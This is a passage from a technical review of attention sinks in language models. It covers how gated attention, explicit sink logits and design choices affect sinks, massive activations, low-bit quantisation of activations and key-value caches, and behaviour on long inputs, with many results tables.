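| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head and channel | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One factor per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to values, not to the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
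| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The results are close to what the off-switch account predicts. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5 cannot turn a head off, and it left the sink almost unchanged. A shared gate can't turn off one head while another stays on, and a gate on the values depends on the tokens that a query attends to, not on the query itself. With either of these two gates, the first token still received about 30% of the attention. That is a substantial drop from 46.7%, so the two gates seem to replace part of the sink's function, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that they do not reduce attention on the first token.

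Massive activations can also shrink while much of the sink remains. With the gate on values, the largest activation was nearly as small as with one factor per head, but the first token received four times as much attention.

Removing the sink cannot explain all of the improvement in perplexity. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink in place and still achieved almost half of the best gate's gain. The model with the shared gate predicted about as well as the model with one factor per head, despite the large difference in attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices combine into a single linear map with limited capacity, and any non-linear function between them makes the combination more expressive. Normalising each head's output separately is also non-linear, and it lowered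 perplexity to 5.85 without a gate.

The gates also made training more stable. In a dense model with 48 layers, doubling the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In a longer run with larger batches, training at 0.008 failed without gates and succeeded with them.

Separate factors for each head and channel add about 200 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model, while one factor per head adds only 1.6 million. Qiu and colleagues report that running time increases by less than 2%. Extra parameters alone do not explain the gain, because adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

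### What the gate has to depend on

Sun and colleagues varied the information their 7-billion-parameter models use to compute the gate. The table shows the resulting sink rates, which compare with a rate of 46.0% without a gate.

| Gate computed from | One factor per channel | One factor per head | One factor for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Nothing (learned constants) | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

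The sink rate was still 41.1% with a gate computed only from the token's position, and 31.1% with one computed from the token's initial vector. A successful gate therefore needs to respond to the context, which the current hidden state contains, and to act on each head separately. Sun and colleagues say the sinks were entirely eliminated in the two best cases, but about one head in twenty was still a sink head.

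These results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues. In both studies, a gate shared by all heads preserved about two thirds of the sink. This agreement is good evidence because the two groups used different architectures, data and metrics.

The effect on prediction is less consistent, though replacing the sink did no clear harm. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all the models that Sun and colleagues trained with gates, compared with 10.1 without a gate. Their learning rate was 0.0003, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 0.002 or more. If much of the benefit comes from stability at high learning rates, a gate would have little to improve at the lower rate.

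Unlike a sink, such a gate cannot depend directly on whether the query matches a key. This seems to matter little in practice, presumably because earlier layers have already added information about the context to the hidden state.

### Spectral and gradient effects of the gate

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* gives a mathematical account of how gating weakens sinks. Let $Y = AV$ be the matrix of a head's outputs, with one row per token. If the values were random and varied equally in all directions, with variance $\sigma^2$, the average similarity between the outputs of different tokens would be

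$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{d}\, Y Y^\top\right] = \sigma^2 \sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is the column of attention weights on token $j$. A sink has a column of large weights, so it contributes one dominant pattern across tokens, the "spike" in the title. Suppose that this pattern has strength $s_i$ at token $i$, with squares that sum to 1, and points in the direction $u$ of the head's output. The gate then retains a share of its energy equal to

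$$\alpha = \sum_i s_i^2\, \lVert \Gamma_i u \rVert^2 \le 1$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the gate's factors for token $i$.

This inequality holds for any pattern, so it cannot explain why a gate would weaken sinks in particular. In a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gate kept 4.7% of the energy in patterns closely aligned with sinks and 4.4% in the others. A clear difference appeared only after the researchers rescaled every channel to the same variance, when the gate kept 74% and 95%, respectively.

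The assumption about values also conflicts with the off-switch account, in which the sink should add little to the output. In one of the paper's controls, the researchers kept the attention weights but randomly reassigned the values to tokens. The alignment of the dominant pattern with the sinks rose from 0.06 to 0.20 in the model without a gate. They conclude that the pattern does not require a special value at the sink. But an originally small sink value would also produce this increase, because the reassignment would usually give the sink a larger value.

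The second half of the analysis concerns gradients. During training, the first token's value receives the gradient

$$\nabla_{v_1} \mathcal{L} = \sum_t A_{t1}\, \Gamma_t\, \delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output for token $t$. The gate shrinks each term even if the attention weights stay the same. In a Pythia-410M model without gates, the gradient at the first token's value was 25 times the average for other tokens. With gates it was 5.7 times the average, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. If massive activations grow in response to concentrated gradients, as an earlier study proposed, this explains why gates reduce them.

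The gradient effect doesn't explain why heads stop attending to the first token, because it can occur without any change in attention. The two effects together fit the table of gates better than either does alone. Any gate with small factors can weaken the gradients and so limit massive activations, but only a gate that acts on heads separately and responds to the query can replace the sink as an off switch.

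Gating also weakens some sinks without displacing them. When the researchers inserted an end-of-text marker halfway through the input, it was the strongest sink in 91% of cases without gates and 89% with them, but its share of the attention fell from 20% to 5.5%. Some of this attention may be useful, since the marker shows where one document ends and another begins.

### What released models use

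Explicit sink logits and gates both appear in released models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every head in the two GPT-OSS models has its own explicit sink logit. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so these logits account for only 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters.

The explicit sink logit also suits GPT-OSS's attention pattern. Alternate layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens, so in those layers most tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first token. Such tokens typically had no sink in the windowed models that Gu and colleagues studied, but the explicit sink logit is available at every position.

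*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a less common kind of attention. The model merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry, which saves memory on long texts. In some layers, each query then attends only to selected entries and a window of recent tokens. The first token may be merged with others or not selected, so it is not a reliable sink.

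DeepSeek-V4 has another feature that should make ordinary sinks less effective. Each compressed entry serves as both key and value, and RMSNorm sets its scale just before attention. An ordinary sink has a key that attracts queries and a value close to zero, but a vector of roughly fixed length that serves as both can't be close to zero. Attention on an entry will therefore change the head's output unless the output matrix discards that entry's direction. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a revised form of compressed attention in all but two layers, so the details of V4 may not apply to it.

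Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed the gates that Qiu and colleagues tested, adopted them in Qwen3-Next, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*.

These replacements have not removed every sink. The first token still attracts attention in the smaller GPT-OSS model and in DeepSeek-V4, perhaps because a sink token's logit depends on the query, which makes it useful even when the model also has a constant logit. In vision transformers, gating also left broadcast sinks, which do not switch heads off.

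## What low-precision arithmetic shows

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up computation. Sinks make quantisation harder in two ways, and a model can have either problem without the other. The massive activations on sink tokens stretch the range that a few bits have to cover, which leaves little precision for ordinary values. Rounding errors in the sink's key and value also affect every later token that attends to it.

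### Scales and levels

A quantiser divides each number $x$ by a scale $s$, rounds the result to an integer and limits it to the range that $b$ bits allow:

$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}(x/s),\; -(2^{b-1}-1),\; 2^{b-1}-1\right)$$

With 8 bits, the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest value is 1,000, the scale must be about 7.9, and every value between −3.9 and 3.9 becomes zero. If the largest value is 10, the scale is only about 0.08. With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7, and the two scales become about 143 and 1.4. A smaller scale would preserve the ordinary values better but clip the largest ones. Some quantisers also add an offset, so that the levels run from the smallest value to the largest instead of being symmetric around zero.

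The damage from one outlier depends on how many numbers share its scale. A per-tensor scale covers all tokens and channels at one point in the model, so a massive activation on BOS reduces precision for the whole text. With per-token scales, it affects only the other channels of BOS. Per-channel scales would isolate a channel that is large on every token, but they work poorly for activations because a matrix multiplication sums over channels, and different scales cannot be factored out of that sum. A block scale covers a small group of values, such as 16 neighbouring channels of one token. Scales can also be fixed in advance from sample texts (static) or computed for each input (dynamic).

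### The argument that idle heads cause outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argued that outliers arise because attention heads learn to do nothing. In two late layers of BERT, more than 97% of the outliers were at separators, full stops and commas, which are the tokens idle heads attend to.

*Quantizable Transformers* argues that an idle head must score the tokens it attends to far above all others, because softmax never outputs exactly zero. Normalisation shrinks outliers before the head computes its scores, so the preceding feed-forward block has to output a very large value to create that gap. Since the other tokens' weights never reach zero, the gradient keeps widening the gap, and the outlier grows as training continues.

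To test this, "Quantizable Transformers" trained models with clipped softmax or gated attention, which let a head do nothing without extreme scores. It then quantised weights and activations to 8 bits with static scales. The table shows accuracy for the vision transformer ViT and perplexity for the other models.

| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Before quantisation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
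| BERT | Softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 22 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 39 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Softmax | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 63 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 9 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT-1.3B | Softmax | 428 | 12.13 | 990 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gated | 67 | 12.21 | 29.95 |
| ViT | Softmax | 359 | 80.8% | 69.2% |
| ViT | Gated | 80 | 81.0% | 79.8% |

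Quantisation ruined the ordinary BERT model but hardly affected the modified ones. Gating also helped the largest OPT model, but quantisation still more than doubled its perplexity.

Clipped softmax failed on OPT-125M, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The largest activation fell, but kurtosis, which measures how far the extremes stand out from the rest, rose from 1,778 to 19,728. Quantisation error depends on the size of the outliers relative to the ordinary values, so reducing the largest activation does not help if the ordinary values shrink proportionally more.

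*From Attention to Activation* instead attributes the outliers mainly to optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight separately, though it attributes the dominance of the first token to softmax. It proposes adding one to the softmax denominator and training with a new optimiser, OrthoAdam, which transforms gradients with orthogonal matrices. But Adam cannot be the whole explanation, because Zuhri and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and gated attention still made the largest activation much smaller.

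### Peak activations in current models

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation anywhere in each of 24 open models, all run on the same 5,000 texts. The last column of the table shows the 8-bit scale needed to cover that activation.

| Model | Largest activation | 8-bit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 1 |
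| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 278 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | at least 43,008 | 339 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 5,483 |

Twenty of the 24 models have massive activations by the 2024 definition. In the Qwen2.5-7B layer with the peak activation, 99% of values are below about 4, so 8-bit quantization with a single scale of 104 would round nearly all of them to zero.

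The model family matters more than size. The low peaks in Qwen3.5 fit the evidence on gating, since its softmax layers have gated outputs, but the family also differs from Qwen3 in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that two mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than dense models of similar size. However, GPT-OSS-20B has one of the higher peaks even though it is a mixture-of-experts model with an explicit sink logit, so neither feature guarantees a low peak. Its peak also contradicts the report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that GPT-OSS has no massive activations.

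Very large values cause problems even at 16 bits. Many models use BF16, a floating-point format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near Gemma 3's peak of 696,320, the gap is 4,096, so adding 1,000 to that value changes nothing. Small values in other channels keep their precision because each number has its own exponent. The older FP16 format cannot represent Gemma 3's peak because its largest value is 65,504. Qiu and colleagues suggest that gated attention makes BF16 training more stable partly by shrinking massive activations, which reduces rounding errors.

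Chen and colleagues also quantised the peak layer of eight models to 8 bits, using one scale for the whole tensor. When the scale covered the peak, the squared error was roughly 4% to 10% of the squared signal in most models with medium or high peaks, compared with 0.1% in Qwen3.5-0.8B. When they clipped the top 0.1% of values instead, the error rose to between 91% and 95%.

These figures suggest that covering the peak erased almost all ordinary values. If clipping the peaks loses over 90% of the squared signal, ordinary values make up less than 10%, and covering the peak lost about that much. However, the size of the peak does not fully predict the error, since two other Qwen3.5 models had much larger errors than Qwen3.5-0.8B despite fairly low peaks.

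### Hybrid models

Many recent models use softmax attention in only some layers and cheaper linear attention in the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found massive activations in 12 public models of this kind, with up to 397 billion parameters. The activations rise just before each softmax layer. In experimental models with one softmax layer in twelve, they fell between peaks to an average of 5% to 47% of the peak, depending on the model. In those with one in three, they stayed at 78% to almost 100%. Static scales chosen for each layer should therefore help more in models with few softmax layers. Gates on the softmax layers made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them.

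A quantiser cannot safely discard these values. In six hybrid models, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest entries to zero before every softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. The largest relative drop was on a retrieval test called NIAH-3, from 36.9% to 4.3%. Removing four random entries had little effect in the two models where they tried it. Setting an entry to zero changes it more than clipping does, so these figures overstate the harm from clipping.

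### 4-bit formats with block scales

Newer 4-bit formats limit the effect of an outlier to a small block of values. MXFP4 has a scale for every 32 values and NVFP4 for every 16. Both store each value as a floating-point number with magnitude 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, which is multiplied by the scale. If the largest entry in an NVFP4 block is 1,000, the scale is about 167 and entries below about 42 become zero. This affects at most 15 other entries, whereas 4-bit quantization with one scale for the whole token could zero nearly all of the token's other 4,095 entries.

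*Four Over Six* (2025) explains that these formats represent the outliers with almost no error. Most of the remaining error comes from values just below a block's maximum, where the levels are furthest apart. A value equal to 5 times the scale has to be rounded to 4 or 6 times the scale, an error of 20%. Plain rounding reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four tests from 75.0% to 72.0%, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B's from 56.7% to 52.3%.

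Block scales also protect current hybrid models. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model in NVFP4. In 10% to 32% of the model's activation blocks, one value dominated the others, but rounding the activations caused an error of only 7.5% to 9.2% in every type of layer. Rounding the weights caused a larger error of 10.5% to 11.9%.

The block size matters. *ReQAT* (2026) has to spread outliers within each block before it can use MXFP4, but not for NVFP4. Outliers cause the most trouble at the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, whose input is a product of two projections. In Llama models, the same kind of product amplifies the first token. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026) likewise found that this matrix and one of the two projections before it are the most sensitive to 4-bit rounding, and that attention matrices are much less sensitive.

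With block scales, a channel that is large on every token can do more harm than a massive activation on one token, because it reduces its neighbours' precision throughout the text. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that outliers changed from drifting spikes at training step 400 to fixed "hot channels" by step 15,000. *MpFA* (2026) found such channels in queries and keys, and subtracts their average over the text before rounding. Not all of these channels are related to sinks. *HiFA4* (2026) traced one outlier in the keys to a single large normalisation weight, which affects all tokens equally.

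### Rotating outliers and computing the sink in advance

Integer formats with larger groups need other remedies. SmoothQuant divides large activation channels by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which moves the difficulty into the weights. Rotation methods such as QuaRot multiply activations by an orthogonal matrix $H$ and undo this in the weights $W$:

$$xW = (xH)(H^\top W)$$

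Without rounding, the result is unchanged. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, spreads one entry of size $a$ across $n$ entries of size $a/\sqrt{n}$. The last feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B takes 11,008 inputs, so an outlier of 1,500 should shrink to about 14. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured nearly 15 in *PrefixQuant*.

But rotation doesn't shorten the vector, so the sink token's entries remain hundreds of times larger than those of ordinary tokens. PrefixQuant keeps the sink out of the quantised computation. It places the tokens that most often have massive activations at the start of every input, so that later tokens no longer develop such activations. For Llama-3-8B, the prefix is just BOS, while for Llama-2-7B it also includes a full stop and a line break. The full-precision model computes the prefix's keys and values once, and the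 quantised model reuses them for every text.

The effect was large in the second block of Llama-2-7B. With 4-bit activations, the squared error was 54.63 without a remedy, 7.88 with rotation, and 0.04 with both rotation and the prefix. Two of 2,048 tokens had accounted for 94.7% of the error. Squared error gives large vectors more weight, so it does not prove harm to the model by itself, but perplexity improved too. The next table shows the effect of adding one technique at a time to Llama-3-8B, with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits.

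| Technique added | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 1,282 |
| Rotation | 25.0 |
| Search for better scales | 11.7 |
| Prefix in full precision | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.2 |
| No quantisation | 6.1 |

The prefix helped even more with static activation scales, reducing perplexity from 141.0 to 7.9. This fits the stretched-range explanation, because all tokens share a static scale. With per-token scales, the sink cannot directly stretch other tokens' scales, so much of the improvement from 11.7 to 7.5 probably comes from removing errors in the sink itself. Some of it may come from the search for better scales, which works better without extreme values.

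Chen and colleagues compared the full method with three methods based on rotation. Again, everything was at 4 bits in Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Perplexity | Five reasoning tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quantisation | 6.14 | 72.7% | 62.1% |
| QuaRot (random rotation) | 8.41 | 65.2% | 34.3% |
| DuQuant (two transformations) | 8.14 | 67.1% | 50.8% |
| SpinQuant (learned rotation) | 7.36 | 68.2% | 51.9% |
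| PrefixQuant, dynamic | 7.26 | 71.3% | 56.0% |
| PrefixQuant, static | 7.43 | 71.1% | 54.7% |

PrefixQuant lost less than two points on the reasoning tests but at least six on MMLU, so the easier tests understate the damage. SpinQuant learns its rotation on WikiText-2, the dataset used for the perplexity test, so its perplexity may look too good. With PrefixQuant, the 4-bit Llama-2-7B processed prompts about 2.7 times as fast as the 16-bit version and generated text about 2.1 times as fast.

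*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes an earlier, similar method that searches for prefix tokens that minimise quantisation error and then tunes their stored keys and values. According to Chen and colleagues, such a search can take 12 hours for Llama-3-8B, compared with 12 seconds for theirs.

### Errors in the sink's cached key and value

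A long text can need so much memory for its key-value cache that engineers quantise the cache even when they leave the activations at 16 bits. An error in the sink's key then changes the sink logit. If the error is $\delta$, the gate identity gives

$$\frac{\hat{G}}{1-\hat{G}} = e^{-\delta}\, \frac{G}{1-G}$$

In the earlier example with "cats" and "sleep", the implicit gate was 0.064. An error that lowers the sink logit by 1 raises the gate to 0.16, so the head lets through about two and a half times as much from the other tokens. The same error should affect most later tokens similarly, because queries in a sink head match the sink's key closely. An error in the sink's value adds nearly the same unwanted vector to all of them. An error in an ordinary token's key or value matters only where a query attends to that token.

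*KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) shows that the sink can also make other cached entries less precise, even though its own key and value are unusually small. If the keys of ordinary tokens lie between 4 and 6 in some channel, a 4-bit quantiser with an offset needs steps of 0.13. If a sink with a key entry of 0 shares the scale, the steps grow to 0.4. In LLaMA2-7B, leaving the sinks out reduced the squared error of keys by up to 81% with static per-token scales and up to 43% with static per-channel scales. With dynamic per-token scales, the sinks did not affect other tokens, and the sinks' own errors were small.

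Average error can understate the harm from rounding, because it weights every token equally even if the sink receives most of the attention. According to *KVarN* (2026), errors also build up across layers and later tokens, because a rounded cache in one layer distorts the hidden states from which the next layer computes its keys and values.

A common remedy is to keep the first few cached tokens in 16 bits, but this misses sinks later in the text. KVSink protects tokens with large values in a known massive channel at the layer where massive activations first appear. In LLaMA2-70B with a 4-bit static cache, protecting five such tokens left perplexity 2.5 above the original, whereas protecting the first five tokens left it at 59.5. Su and Yuan also added KVSink to KVQuant, which already protects the first token. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity with a cache of about 2 bits per number.

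| Model | 16-bit cache | KVQuant | KVQuant with KVSink |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |

KVSink's advantage shrinks when KVQuant also stores its most extreme 1% of values in 16 bits, which adds about 0.3 bits per number. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity is then 5.53 without KVSink and 5.44 with it.

KVSink detects sinks at only one layer and only while the model processes the prompt, so it should miss secondary sinks that start in later layers or appear thousands of tokens into a generated solution. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) also checks for outlier tokens during generation. Each time it quantises a group of tokens, it moves the outliers to a small full-precision pool and replaces them in the group with average values, so they don't enlarge the quantisation scale. Finding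 the exact sinks takes time, so *InnerQ* (2026) still uses the simpler approach of keeping a fixed number of first tokens, along with the most recent tokens, in 16 bits.

### Quantising models trained to have few outliers

Changing the attention mechanism before training could make these additions unnecessary. Zuhri and colleagues quantised their softmax and Softpick models with several methods. The table shows the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text after quantisation with GPTQ, which rounds the weights.

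| Model | Precision | Softmax | Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | Unquantised | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| 340M | 3 bits | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| 340M | 2 bits | 4,082 | 893 |
| 1.8B | Unquantised | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| 1.8B | 3 bits | 19.2 | 21.8 |
| 1.8B | 2 bits | 4,660 | 336 |

The Softpick paper concludes that quantised Softpick models outperform softmax models. This holds for the smaller model at low precision, but the larger Softpick model is worse at 3 bits because it was already worse before quantisation. At 2 bits, none of the models is usable. The larger models' 2-bit and 3-bit results with another method, HQQ, are identical and almost equal to the unquantised scores, so the quantisation probably did not take effect.

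GPTQ leaves activations at 16 bits, so it does not test the main advantage of small activations. Small activations may still help indirectly, because a massive activation amplifies any rounding error in the weights it is multiplied by. The 8-bit tests by Bondarenko and colleagues are more direct evidence, although their language models had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Zuhri and colleagues' short training runs suggest which designs would make activations easier to quantise. Activation kurtosis was 6,453 with softmax, 1,800 with an explicit sink logit, 574 with one added to the denominator, 282 with Softpick and 136 with gated attention. Kurtosis predicts quantised accuracy only roughly. Su and colleagues' survey lists the development of standard benchmarks for comparing such remedies as a task for future research.

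### Sinks without massive activations

Since a model can form sinks without massive activations, engineers don't have to remove the sink to make activations easier to quantise. The second normalisation that Sun and colleagues added to each block left the sinks largely intact and would shrink the 8-bit scale needed to cover the peak from 30 to 4. A scale of 4 may still be too coarse for many ordinary values.

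Such a model would still need an accurate cached key and value for its sink, so a low peak activation doesn't show that a 2-bit cache is safe. KVSink could also miss the sinks, because it looks for massive activations. Researchers could separate the two problems by quantising only the model's activations in one test and only its cache in another.

Gated attention should reduce both problems, because it shrinks massive activations and leaves less attention on the first token. An error in a gate directly affects one head's output at one token, whereas an error in a sink's key affects every later query that uses it. An explicit sink logit has no cached key or value to damage, and storing one 16-bit number per head takes almost no memory. GPT-OSS-20B has such logits but also has massive activations and some ordinary BOS sinks, so it may still need protection against both problems.

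## Tests on long inputs

Experiments clearly show that several models break on long inputs when software deletes the sink from their key-value cache. The evidence is weaker on whether sinks make a model miss facts in a long text, and on whether a model built without sinks handles long texts better. Much of that evidence suggests causes other than the sink.

### What happens when the sink leaves the cache

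A chatbot that runs for days has to delete old entries from its cache. The simplest method, window attention, keeps only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested it on long books, with and without keeping the first few tokens in the cache. The table shows perplexity for different numbers of first tokens kept. The total cache size is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

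| Model | No first tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

A few tokens out of thousands determine whether Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B work. The damage is much smaller in the other two models.

The gate identity explains the collapse. Deleting the sink sets its attention weight to zero, which opens the implicit gate completely, so a head's output changes from about $G\,\tilde{o}_i$ to $\tilde{o}_i$. In the earlier example with a gate of 0.064, the output from the other tokens becomes about 16 times as large. Nearly all heads in Llama-2-7B are sink heads, so deleting the sink causes many of them to add at full strength the output they would normally suppress.

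In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) tested whether this unwanted output is worse than no output. In Mistral-7B, Oskin moved heads' attention from the sinks to the last 64 tokens, spreading it evenly. In both layers tested, this did more harm than zeroing the heads.

Losing the old text does not by itself break the model. Another method discards the same text but recomputes all the hidden states in the window for each new token. The first token in the window then attends only to itself, so it can become a new sink, and perplexity stays low. Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. It has nearly the same perplexity as recomputation, is up to 22 times as fast per token, and remained stable over 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM also renumbers positions within the cache. If tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8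 remain, they count as positions 0 to 6 and the next token as position 7, so no position goes beyond those used in training.

Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters to see whether a different design would make streaming easier. The table shows perplexity on one book with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Design | No first tokens | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.9 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
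| One added to the softmax denominator | 29,214 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Learned sink token before every training text | 1,235 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

With a learned sink token, keeping that one token is enough, but the model depends on it more than the ordinary model depends on its first token. Surprisingly, the model in the second row, which adds one to the softmax denominator, broke down most, even though the added one lets every head attend to almost nothing no matter which tokens are deleted. Its heads must still have relied on the first token, perhaps because the built-in sink logit is fixed at zero.

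According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, StreamingLLM's mechanism is now in Hugging Face's and NVIDIA's software libraries and in OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI's models match the mechanism only loosely, since their explicit sink logit is not a cached token and cannot drop out of the cache. The survey by Su and colleagues reports that many methods for compressing the cache or skipping parts of the attention computation also preserve the sink tokens.

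### Stable text without memory

StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent, but the model cannot use text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues showed this by asking a version of Llama-2-7B with a 32,000-token context about lines a fixed distance back in a text stream. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four cache sizes, each including the first four tokens.

| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
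|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.6 | 50.1 | 40.5 |
| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 62.8 | 46.9 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.7 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

StreamingLLM's accuracy drops to zero once the answer leaves the cache, so it suits streams in which each question needs only recent text. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-Chat on a continuous stream of self-contained science questions. With StreamingLLM, the model answered 91.4% of the easier questions correctly, about as many as when it received each question separately. With window attention, it answered 0.1% of them correctly.

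Keeping only a few first tokens works less well for questions about long documents. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 with StreamingLLM's cache holding four first tokens and 3,496 recent ones, compared with 18.7 when it received the first and last 1,750 tokens of the input. Keeping 1,750 first tokens in the cache raised the score to 18.2. The beginning of the text matters here for its content, which the sink cannot replace.

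Oskin found a similar gap on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-input tasks such as finding planted facts. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.9 with full attention and 14.8 with only a window of about 8,000 recent tokens. Oskin then stored all older keys and values outside the graphics processor and loaded back the passages that shared a rare word with the question. This raised the score to 70.8. On Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, the same method scored 67.8, compared with 75.5 for full attention.

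The streaming results also show that a model can have trouble finding a fact that is in its cache. When the answer was 2,300 tokens back, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 40.5% as the cache grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The sink was present in every case, so a missing sink cannot explain the decline.

### How irrelevant documents crowd out the right one

Gollapudi and colleagues examined this kind of failure in BlockSearch, the small retrieval model from their threshold experiment. BlockSearch is based on Qwen3-0.6B and has 0.6 billion parameters. Its input consists of many short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a question. The model must output the code of the document that answers the question. Tokens in a document can attend only to that document, while tokens in the question can attend to the whole input. They trained BlockSearch on sets of 256 documents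 and tested it on sets of 500 to 10,000.

The table splits the attention output of layer 19, just before the model produces the first digit, into the contributions of different tokens. It shows the length of each contribution relative to the whole output, for web-search questions from MS MARCO. The contributions point in different directions, so their relative lengths don't add up to one.

| Documents | Correct answers | Right document | Content of other documents | First tokens of all documents |
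|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The right document's contribution almost disappears, but the length of the layer's whole output vector falls by only 36%. The layer still adds a large vector to the residual stream, but it now comes from the wrong documents. The model also gives many different wrong answers instead of a single default one.

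These measurements are evidence against the sink being the main cause. The documents' first tokens receive much of the attention in many heads, but their contribution to the output grows only from 0.21 to 0.35. Most of the output comes from the content of irrelevant documents.

Every document starts with the same token, which attends only to itself, so 10,000 documents supply 10,000 sinks with identical keys. If the queries stayed the same, going from 500 to 10,000 documents would raise the combined sink logit by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, which is the increase needed to keep a gate closed as the input grows. BlockSearch therefore has a threshold that rises with the number of documents, but it still loses the right document.

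Attention dilution in the narrow sense of adding more competitors also explains only part of the problem. In the six heads of layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal, the right document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds against all the other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 comes from a drop in the right document's scores relative to the others', presumably because the model had never trained on such large sets.

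Some of the information survives in individual heads. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in the layer gave the right document the highest score for 33% of questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, these figures were 8% and 0.2%.

Larger models can decline too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on this task, fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. Its attention weights are not public, so the cause may be different. In a second small model, based on SmolLM2-360M, the right document's contribution fell from 0.64 to 0.00, the same pattern as in the first.

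### Why a threshold cannot reverse dilution

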